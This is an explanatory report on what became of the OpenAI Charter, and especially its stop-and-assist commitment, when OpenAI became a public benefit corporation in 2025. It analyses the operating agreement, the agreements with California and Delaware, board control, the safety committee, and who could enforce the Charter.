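# What happened to the OpenAI Charter when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation

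## What the Charter says, and what bound OpenAI to it before 2025

The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2018. Until October 2025, the agreement that governed OpenAI's for-profit arm put the Charter's principles ahead of making money. That contractual priority ended when OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The Charter remained published, and OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware mention it by name.

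OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, did not want Google or any other commercial company to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the Charter sets out how OpenAI intends to do this.

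### The four principles

Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's good, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The same section includes the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act loyally and carefully in the interest of someone whose affairs you look after. The line is only rhetoric on a web page, but the legal structure OpenAI built a year later made it close to literally true.

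In "Technical leadership", OpenAI justifies building AGI by arguing that it would have too little influence if it only did policy and safety advocacy, so it has to work at the cutting edge. In "Cooperative orientation", it commits to working with other research and policy institutions and to providing public goods. In 2018 that meant publishing most of its research, though OpenAI already expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

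Under "long-term safety", OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt it. It also makes a stop-and-assist commitment, because it fears that the last stretch of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" gets close to AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details are left to "case-by-case agreements", but OpenAI gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

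This promise is vague. The Charter contains no test of value alignment, and it doesn't specify who would judge whether a rival passes, what the assistance would consist of, or whose estimate of the odds would count. Seven years later, Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, still wanted the state authorities to find out whether OpenAI regarded any other leading AI company as aligned with its mission. If OpenAI regarded none of them as aligned, the commitment could never take effect.

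The commitment to stop racing if someone trustworthy is ahead also fits a little awkwardly with technical leadership, which requires OpenAI to race in order to have influence. The two are consistent only if building AGI is a means to an end. OpenAI took that view in the Charter's opening lines, where it wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. Brockman repeated the point in a 2019 interview: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

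### Charter, mission and certificate of incorporation

People often confuse the Charter with OpenAI's mission and its certificate of incorporation. The mission is the single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, which the Charter contains along with the principles. The certificate is the legal document that created the nonprofit under Delaware law, and it binds the nonprofit's directors.

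OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), submitted to California's charity registry, included a copy of the original certificate, which was filed on 8 December 2015. Under that certificate, the nonprofit's purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit, and never "for the private gain of any person". The certificate does not mention AGI, and the Charter did not yet exist. In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate to include the mission sentence but not the Charter's principles, which stayed on the website.

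The mission and the Charter were still separate in 2025. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, one paragraph covers the mission, as codified in the nonprofit's certificate, and another covers the Charter, which the new company will publish. The word "charter" can be confusing because American lawyers commonly use it for any certificate of incorporation, as the memorandum does in the phrase "PBC Delaware charter". OpenAI's tax returns use different wording again, which OpenAI has edited without changing the Charter. Simon Willison compared the returns year by year on his weblog and found that OpenAI dropped a passage about building AI as part of a larger community in 2018 and cut "as a whole" from "benefit humanity as a whole" in 2020.

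### The structure of 2019 to 2025

At first the nonprofit did the research itself, funded by $130.5 million in donations. By 2018 its board had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power the work required. In March 2019 OpenAI therefore announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees (OpenAI, 2019). Returns above a cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

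The nonprofit's board controlled the capped-profit company through OpenAI GP LLC, a wholly owned subsidiary of the nonprofit that managed the company. The capped-profit company employed most of the staff. A holding company held the stakes of investors, employees and the nonprofit, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

The capped-profit company started as a limited partnership and later became a limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose owners set most of the rules in a contract called the operating agreement. Under OpenAI's operating agreement, the company's duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" was to "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI also warned investors in the agreement that the company might never make a profit and could put all its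 cash back into research, and it printed this warning in a big purple box at the front of the paperwork. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

It is hard to know how the rest of the contract qualified this priority clause because the full operating agreement was not public, as Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out in a second letter in May 2025. Outsiders had the excerpts that OpenAI released and the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), an affiliated holding company, which has almost the same words as the clause on its cover. Altman signed the Aestas agreement on behalf of the manager entity.

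OpenAI's lawyers also quoted the clause in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, but they replaced the reference to the Charter with an ellipsis, leaving only the duty to the mission. They may have cut it just for brevity. But OpenAI was then offering to carry the mission over into the new company, and a reader of the letter would not have learned that the Charter had ever ranked above profit.

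### Why this gave the Charter legal force

A published statement of principles has little binding force by itself. Not For Private Gain argued in its May letter that OpenAI's old structure made the Charter enforceable, because the contract term, the nonprofit's control, and the states' supervision of charities worked together.

The contract term mattered because managers' fiduciary duties are much easier to rewrite or even remove in an LLC (Weiss, 2026, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*). In an ordinary corporation, directors owe those duties to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI used the LLC's freedom to give the mission and the Charter the priority that investors' interests would normally have. An investor who complained that OpenAI had given up revenue to help a rival would already have agreed to that priority in the contract they signed.

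Such a clause does little if the people in charge would profit from ignoring it, so the nonprofit's control mattered. Its board could govern the company through the manager entity without the investors' consent. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI explained what this meant for stop-and-assist. It was willing to "merge with a value-aligned organization" even if investors got less or nothing, which is why the commitment is also called "merge and assist".

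A charity's directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, which Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, calls "a binding commitment made to the public". In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". If the board fails in that duty, there are no shareholders to sue the directors, and the people the charity is meant to benefit are usually too many and too scattered to go to court. In OpenAI's case, they are everyone. The law therefore gives the job of enforcing the duty to the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity". California's attorney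 general has a similar role over charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

Suppose that in 2024 a suitable rival had come within two years of AGI, and OpenAI's board had kept competing to protect its investors' returns. The board could not have claimed a duty to make money, because the contract ranked profit below the Charter, and it could not have claimed that it lacked the power to stop. An attorney general could have sued on the ground that the directors were betraying the charity's purpose.

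The coalition made this argument while campaigning against OpenAI's plans. The argument is stronger for the mission than for the Charter's separate promises, because attorneys general police a charity's purpose and the nonprofit's certificate contained the mission. The Charter applied through the operating agreement, which placed its principles above profit but didn't make them more precise. A judge would still have had to decide whether a given rival was "value-aligned", and a board that sincerely thought no rival was would have had a decent defence.

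The structure was severely tested once, over a different matter, when the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission demanded it, even at the risk of wiping out the investors. Virtually all the employees backed Altman, he returned, and all but one of the original directors left. OpenAI's lawyers say governance improved afterward, with five new independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Fried and Reiter consider the episode a failure for both investors and the safety mission, because it endangered the investors and the firm's apparently most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors.

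Either way, the board had the formal power that the structure promised but could not enforce its decision. Weiss's general explanation is that whoever supplies a startup's money, computing power or know-how has leverage over it that formal control rights do not remove. The priority clause gave the directors a legal right to order OpenAI to stop competing and help a rival, but such an order would have harmed employees and investors far more than a change of chief executive, so it is doubtful that a board could have carried it out.

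### What a public benefit corporation is

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders and a stated public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Under section 362(a) of Delaware's corporation law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), in covering OpenAI's change, explained that this lets directors pursue public goals even where sales or profits suffer. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told the newspaper that he liked seeing the form used this way and called it "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with aims beyond shareholder gains.

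The duty to balance gives directors more room to pursue a mission than they would have in a conventional corporation, but it protects the mission less than OpenAI's old operating agreement did, because directors may put the mission first in one decision and profit first in the next. *Not For Private Gain* argued that appointing the right directors does not solve this. A director chosen by the nonprofit has the same duty to balance as one chosen by investors, and if the nonprofit fires a director for favouring profit, the replacement will have the same duty and may make the same choice.

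Weiss doubts that the choice of legal form matters this much. Directors of ordinary corporations can already favour safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term shareholder value, and courts rarely second-guess them. He is probably right that directors may do this, but the old clause required the Charter to come before profit when the two conflicted. The default rules for a public benefit corporation leave that choice to the directors' judgment. Delaware law lets a company write a stricter rule into its certificate of incorporation, and in May 2025 the coalition asked the two attorneys general to insist on one that named the Charter.

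## December 2024 to October 2025: how the Charter entered the agreements with two states

OpenAI left the Charter out of its first public plan for a public benefit corporation (PBC) in December 2024. The Charter appeared ten months later in the agreements OpenAI reached with California and Delaware so that they would not oppose the change.

### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) published a blog post explaining why it wanted a new structure. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Big companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI, and investors who could supply that much wanted ordinary shares. OpenAI also complained that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests" of the people financing the mission, a restriction the old operating agreement was written to impose.

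Under the plan, a Delaware PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC but, as Fortune (2024) reported, would no longer control it. The PBC's stated public benefit would be the OpenAI mission, which its directors would have to balance against other interests. The coalition Not For Private Gain later wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI had not committed to adopting the mission as the PBC's public benefit, but the December plan did include it.

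The post does not mention the Charter, although OpenAI defined AGI in a footnote in almost exactly the Charter's words. OpenAI also dated the current wording of its mission to 2019, when it created the capped-profit company, but the Charter had contained that wording since 2018.

OpenAI wrote in the post that it had learned to think of the mission as "a continuous objective" rather than the building of any single system. The stop-and-assist commitment depends on a recognisable point that one project can approach before the others. If AGI is a long series of systems with no such point, it is much harder to tell when OpenAI should stop competing.

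### The critics' letters and OpenAI's reversal

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing OpenAI's plans on 9 October 2024, after news of them came out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, worked with her. Jennings's spokesman said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) that states rarely intervene in a company's structure like this, and that when Delaware does, the case usually concerns a nonprofit hospital. Jennings hired a Manhattan law firm and the investment bank Moelis to help her staff. The two states' lawyers argued that OpenAI's public mission had to survive the restructuring.

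In April 2025 Not For Private Gain published an open letter urging both attorneys general to step in. More than 30 experts signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees, according to Goldman (2025). The Decoder reproduced the letter's table of six safeguards that the plan put at risk. The coalition expected the plan to end the mission's priority over profit and the leadership's enforceable duty to the charitable purpose. The table also included the stop-and-assist commitment, whose status under the plan the coalition marked as "Unknown".

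On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Board chair Bret Taylor attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. The nonprofit would also become a large shareholder in the PBC, which would share the nonprofit's mission. Neither Taylor nor Altman, whose letter to employees made up most of the announcement, mentioned the Charter.

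Altman confirmed that OpenAI would remove the caps on investors' profits. He wrote that they had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". He was discussing only how OpenAI raises money. But the stop-and-assist commitment also assumes that one project will pull ahead, so anyone who accepts Altman's view of the industry has a reason to think the commitment is outdated too.

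A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that OpenAI had not explained what "control" would mean. The nonprofit had managed the old company, whereas a shareholder with a majority of votes can elect directors but does not manage the company. The Delaware Supreme Court has called such control "often latent and indirect". The coalition still listed the status of the stop-and-assist commitment as "Unknown".

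The coalition mainly asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation stating that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of every other interest. It also wanted the nonprofit to have at least the powers it held under the old operating agreement, including the power to fire executives. If the states did not insist on those powers, the coalition asked for another enforcement scheme in the certificate, as independent and robust as the attorneys general's existing oversight.

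OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta on 15 May to answer a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. In the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), they promised that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. They cited the Charter for its definition of AGI, its mission sentence, and its principle that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", but did not mention stop-and-assist.

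The lawyers' argument for the restructuring is in tension with that commitment. They warned that without more capital OpenAI would fall behind richer companies that had no commitment to safe and socially beneficial AI, and cited spending by Meta, Google and Musk's xAI. If all the leading rivals were like that, OpenAI would have no rival to stop for. The letter does not discuss Anthropic, which Altman had named ten days earlier as another AGI lab organised as a PBC.

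### The closing, and what OpenAI gave up

In September 2025 the two attorneys general told OpenAI that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. That month Taylor (2025) announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the "PBC charter and governance" would establish that the mission must always guide safety decisions. By "PBC charter" he meant the certificate of incorporation, and he did not mention the OpenAI Charter.

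OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. California signed its memorandum on 27 October. On 28 October, Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection and OpenAI announced that the recapitalization was complete. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the PBC had the same mission as the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and that OpenAI had made "several changes" because of its talks with the states. He again did not mention the Charter. *Our structure*, OpenAI's web page on the new arrangement, also describes the shared mission but does not mention the Charter.

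The Foundation received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

In exchange, the profit caps ended. The nonprofit's previous stake was reportedly only about 2%, but it was also entitled to everything above the caps, which could have been worth far more than a 26% stake if OpenAI had succeeded on the scale it hoped for. The coalition Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the exchange was fair because OpenAI had not published the details of the caps or the warrant. It also worried that a warrant with a deadline gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, even though the Foundation is supposed to be the cautious party.

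OpenAI also dropped its commitment to leave AGI to the nonprofit. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI. Neither was true after the closing. The coalition thought the reservation would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ambition to go public. The states preserved the text of the Charter's principle of broadly distributed benefits, but without the profit caps and the AGI reservation, two of the main arrangements that had given it some practical force.

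### What the states wrote about the Charter

The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI agreed in paragraph 3 of their memorandum that the PBC's mission must be identical to the Foundation's, which stays as "currently codified" in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. They agreed in paragraph 4 that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

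Paragraph 4 seems better read as a promise by OpenAI to use the Charter's principles, although it directly requires the PBC only to publish the Charter. The rest of the sentence describes the Charter in words that closely follow its introduction, but it also states that the PBC "will use" the principles, which would be false if the company published the Charter and ignored it. The paragraph appears in a list that opens with "It is therefore agreed", and California relied on that list in deciding not to object. On a narrower reading, OpenAI complies by keeping the Charter on a web page, and a careful drafter who wanted a promise to use the principles could have written it more plainly.

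The Delaware Department of Justice's announcement was plainer. It listed the commitments Jennings had secured as a condition of not objecting. One was that the PBC would have the nonprofit's mission, including "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter.

Delaware's announcement summarizes the Statement of No Objection, which is the operative text. Not For Private Gain cited both paragraph 3 of the Statement and paragraph 4 of California's memorandum for a single quotation, which describes the Charter as containing the principles the PBC "will use". Delaware's paragraph on safety decisions, which the coalition quoted in full, matches California's almost word for word. The two states' terms on the Charter are therefore probably much the same, and the announcement's stronger wording mostly shows how Delaware's officials understood the terms they had obtained.

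An attorney in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that "the charter was important to us" and called it one of the key concessions the office had won. The coalition repeated the remark and took it to be about the OpenAI Charter. That is the natural reading, but the attorney could have meant the certificate of incorporation, which contained other concessions to the states.

In May, the coalition had asked for a duty to the Charter in the certificate, which was much more than it got. It acknowledged that the stop-and-assist commitment would need to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally. It still welcomed the result because OpenAI had recommitted to stopping and assisting under some circumstances.

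The coalition also hoped the Charter would protect the meaning of the mission. In March 2025 OpenAI had told the US government that its mission was to ensure that "as AI advances, it benefits everyone", and that it was building AI to help people solve hard problems, which almost any AI company could claim. The Charter makes loosening the mission in this way harder to defend because it describes a situation in which OpenAI would serve its mission by ceasing to compete. This is probably the Charter's most useful role in the agreements, since an attorney general can use it to interpret the mission even if the stop-and-assist commitment is too vague to apply by itself.

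### Safety decisions and control of the company

The strongest terms in the agreements concern safety. Under paragraph 8 of California's memorandum, the PBC's certificate of incorporation must require its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". This restores part of the mission's old priority over profit, in a document that binds the directors. But the old clause covered every decision and named the Charter alongside the mission, and the new one omits the Charter.

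The agreements count everything the Safety and Security Committee decides as a safety issue, but they don't settle whether a decision to stop competing and help a rival would be one. The Charter lists that commitment under long-term safety, which is a good argument that it would. The directors would then have to ignore the cost to shareholders. If they treated the decision as business strategy instead, they would have to balance that cost, which would be enormous, against the mission.

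The committee belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model's measured risk is below OpenAI's own threshold. The PBC and the Foundation also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice". A board resolution of 15 September 2024 sets out that practice. The resolution was not public, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release it.

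Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, remained the committee's chair. The chair cannot be a director of the PBC, but can attend all its board meetings and receives all the safety information its directors receive.

The Foundation controls the PBC as the only holder of its Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the California Attorney General and OpenAI did not call this right "sole". The PBC's certificate also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares, and the Foundation would then lose its right to appoint directors.

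At the closing, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI said it wanted "to avoid fragmented governance". The drawback was that the Foundation's directors were supervising themselves. The states required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties from the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, which means they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the PBC's board decides whether a director has such a relationship.

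Several terms are meant to keep the states and the public informed. At least once a year, the PBC must publish a report that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior people from the PBC must be available to meet them every quarter. OpenAI also agreed to keep both headquarters in California, to continue reducing risks to teenagers, and to give the Foundation free access to the PBC's research, models and staff where it reasonably needs them.

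### Whether OpenAI can edit the Charter

The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval for one list of changes, and the Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to changes on another. Neither list includes an edit to the Charter.

| Change | Foundation's written approval | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| The PBC's stated mission | Required | 21 days |
| Sale or change of control of the PBC | Required | 21 days |
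| Reduction of the Class N shares' rights | Required if it singles out those shares for harm | 21 days if material |
| The PBC's corporate governance guidelines | Required | Not listed |
| The safety committee's authority | Not listed | In advance, if material |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | Not listed | 21 days |
| The OpenAI Charter | Not listed | Not listed |

California can hire experts to review any proposed change on the 21-day list, at the Foundation's expense. The Delaware Department of Justice's announcement described its own right more loosely, as advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". Although that wording could arguably cover a rewrite of the company's principles, Not For Private Gain matched Delaware's notice term to California's 21-day list and described both as covering the Foundation's rights, changes of control and changes to the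 mission.

OpenAI might still need California's agreement to change the Charter, depending on which text paragraph 4 refers to. The paragraph identifies the Charter only by its web address, with no date or attached copy. If it refers to the text posted there in October 2025, OpenAI would break the agreement by deleting the stop-and-assist commitment. If it refers to whatever text is posted there at any given time, OpenAI can change its principles by editing its website.

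The wording of the neighbouring paragraph slightly favours the second reading, because the parties tied the mission to its "currently codified" form but did not do so for the Charter. But it would be odd for Delaware's lawyers to regard the Charter as a key concession if OpenAI could rewrite it soon afterwards. The California Attorney General and OpenAI also agreed that no understanding outside the memorandum would bind them, which makes it harder for either to argue later that both knew which version they meant.

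## After the closing: who could enforce the Charter

The old operating agreement, which every investor had signed, ranked the Charter above profit. The PBC's directors are now bound by a certificate of incorporation that does not include the Charter. The states' agreements still give the Charter some legal weight, but it is much less clear who could make OpenAI keep the Charter's promises.

### What the certificate contains

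OpenAI filed the certificate in Delaware on 28 October 2025. A journalist obtained a copy and published it the same day with Obsolete's article *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Article III of the certificate makes the mission the PBC's stated public benefit and contains the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a public benefit corporation's directors to balance other interests against the public benefit "identified in its certificate of incorporation". The PBC's certificate identifies the mission as that benefit and leaves out the Charter, so directors have to weigh the Charter's principles only so far as those principles help explain what the mission requires.

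The test for proper balancing is also lenient. Directors pass it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director who gets the balance wrong but has no conflict of interest is not considered disloyal or in bad faith for the purposes of personal liability. So a director could read the Charter, conclude that helping a rival no longer makes sense, and vote to keep competing without coming close to a breach.

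Any amendment to Article III needs the Foundation's written approval, so if the Charter had been in that article, OpenAI could not have changed it by editing a web page.

### If a safer rival came close to AGI

Suppose that in 2027 another AI company with a strong safety record gets so far ahead that most informed people give it a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Suppose also that everyone agrees the company is value-aligned, although in reality people would keep arguing about that. The PBC's directors discuss the Charter and vote to keep competing.

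**A member of the public** could do almost nothing to enforce the Charter. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so a member of the public cannot sue them over the mission, even though it is meant to benefit all of humanity. California's memorandum applies only to its parties. A rival seeking the assistance promised in the Charter would have no contract to enforce until OpenAI signed one, because the Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements".

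Musk was better placed to sue than most outsiders because he had donated to the nonprofit. But in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the court dismissed his charitable-trust claim, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* pointed out that the verdict left open whether donors can bring such a claim at all. Everyone else can write to an attorney general, as OpenAI's critics did in 2025.

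**Shareholders** can sue to enforce the balancing duty under section 367 only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion at the closing, so 2% was worth about $10 billion. Few investors own that much, and those who do would lose money if the PBC stopped competing. Microsoft could sue with its 27%, but it seems to have little reason to.

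Once a company lists its shares on a national exchange, the threshold falls sharply, to 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. OpenAI was reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), and a campaign group with a few rich donors could afford $2 million. Going public would make it far easier for people who care about the mission to bring a case. They would probably still lose, because a board that had discussed the Charter and given its reasons would pass the lenient test.

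Such shareholders might have a better chance if they sued under the rule that only the mission counts on safety and security issues. Because that rule forbids balancing, they could argue that neither the ownership threshold nor the lenient test applies. The argument is plausible, but it would help them only if competing with the rival counted as a safety and security issue.

**The Foundation's board** has much more power. Its directors owe their duty to the mission and its public beneficiaries, and they could dismiss the PBC's directors and appoint people who take the Charter seriously. The other shareholders could remove the new directors only with two-thirds of the vote. They held 74% of the company at the closing, so if every share carries one vote, the holders of about 90% of those shares would have to vote for removal.

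The Foundation's other powers fit this situation less well. It can veto a sale of the PBC or of its material assets, but the memorandum gives it no power to order one. If assisting the rival meant merging with it, the Foundation could block the merger, but to make it happen, it would have to find PBC directors willing to propose it.

The bigger difficulty is that the two boards have mostly the same members. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board. That left nine of its eleven members on both boards, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. Overruling the PBC's board by a simple majority would take six votes, at least four of them from people who sit on that board.

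Two former OpenAI employees who spoke to Obsolete disagreed about how much this overlap matters. Page Hedley, who helped organise the Not For Private Gain letters, thought it significantly undermined the Foundation's power to hire and fire. Todor Markov thought the problem was somewhat smaller, because the same people still have a legal duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, and an attorney general can enforce it. Markov is right about the law, but an attorney general could enforce that duty only after the board had failed in it, which is the failure Hedley is worried about.

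**The Safety and Security Committee** could stop OpenAI from releasing its next model. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee could stop the PBC from competing by withholding approval from one model after another. It has no evident power to make the PBC lend a rival staff or computing power, or share its research.

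The committee would also have to judge how close the rival was to AGI without access to the rival's models. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the committee's members are part-time directors.

**The attorneys general** have the best chance of enforcing the Charter. The California Attorney General could take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's consent. The memorandum is between the attorney general and the Foundation, so California would probably have to sue the Foundation for failing to make the PBC use the Charter's principles. Either state could also argue under charity law that the Foundation's directors broke their duty to the mission by leaving the PBC's board in place.

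Not For Private Gain described the states' oversight as narrower than before in one way and perhaps stronger in another. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business, so an attorney general could in principle question any of its decisions. The Foundation now controls less, but the states have specific written terms to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask about them. Previously, they had a general power that they seldom used.

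In the example, an attorney general would have to persuade a judge that carrying on betrayed the mission, rather than reflected a view of the mission that reasonable directors could hold. Judges would also be very reluctant to order a company to help its competitor. More realistically, the attorney general would threaten to sue and the Foundation's board would have to explain itself, which might change a close decision.

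Both attorneys general are also elected, and Obsolete argued that the restructuring was more a political question than a legal one. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had privately talked of leaving California if they didn't get their way, although Altman later said he had promised Bonta not to threaten to leave. A governor or legislature that feared losing OpenAI would pressure any attorney general who tried to make it stop competing.

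### Whether competing is a safety issue

The example depends largely on whether the vote to keep competing concerned "safety and security issues", on which only the mission counts. OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets that phrase, as Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026. The contract that sets out the committee's approval right is not public either.

The Charter lists stop-and-assist under long-term safety, which supports treating the vote as a safety issue. The committee could strengthen that case by acting first. The mission-only rule covers "all actions and decisions" of committee members in that role, so if the committee halted a model because releasing it would speed up the race, it could not consider OpenAI's lost revenue.

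But the committee's authority concerns safety "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, and would have to be stretched to cover decisions about which companies to compete with. Not For Private Gain itself expressed regret that the rule did not explicitly extend to other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. A board could argue that the rule does not explicitly extend to corporate strategy either.

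The two parts of the commitment probably fall under different rules. Training and releasing a more dangerous model to catch up with the rival is a safety issue on almost any reading. Handing over staff, research or computing power looks more like an ordinary business decision, where directors have to balance the mission against an enormous cost to shareholders. OpenAI's directors might therefore have a duty to slow down but not to help the rival.

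### Publishing principles and following them

OpenAI could also argue that it agreed only to publish the Charter. Paragraph 4 of California's memorandum is better read as a promise to use the principles too, and Delaware's announcement supports that reading. Even if a court disagreed, California could argue that OpenAI misled the attorney general by agreeing to the terms without ever meaning to use the principles. The memorandum calls its terms "Representations", which OpenAI asserted were true, and California relied on them when it decided not to object. But OpenAI's intent would be hard to prove from a single board vote two years later.

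Even if the PBC's directors had a clear duty to use the Charter's principles, they would still have considerable discretion. The Charter doesn't rank its principles, so the directors could say they had used it and given more weight to technical leadership. This reading is weak because stop-and-assist is an explicit exception to the race for leadership, but a deferential judge might accept it.

A company takes some risk by publishing a promise it has privately given up on. In November 2026, the California Department of Justice accused OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public with assurances about its safeguards, in a lawsuit over a different matter (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). A state could make a similar argument about the Charter if internal documents showed that OpenAI no longer intended to honor stop-and-assist but kept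 it on its website.

OpenAI could settle much of this by explaining how it would apply the commitment. The Not For Private Gain coalition asked for that explanation in November 2025. Ten months later it was still asking, and it also wanted OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that the commitment still stood.

### The critics and the replies

Not For Private Gain considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. It accepted that stop-and-assist did not legally bind the PBC, but still called the adoption of the Charter "an important concession" because it wanted the principles to guide the Foundation's directors and the attorneys general. They can act on the principles even though the certificate imposes no duty to follow the Charter. The coalition expected OpenAI's conduct to matter more than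 the legal terms.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, thought the legal terms hardly mattered. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Before the closing, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had argued that OpenAI as a whole had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, when the nonprofit's board removed Altman and then had to take him back.

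Weissman's pessimism seems about right for the stop-and-assist commitment in particular, though Weissman overstated the general point. The board did try to impose its judgment in 2023, and the committee has since delayed models. But a delay is a far smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than stopping would be, and the nonprofit's board lost the one time it tried to impose a large one.

Not For Private Gain came close to his view when it discussed the overlapping boards. The coalition wrote that if the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, their power to appoint its board would mostly protect them against big shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk.

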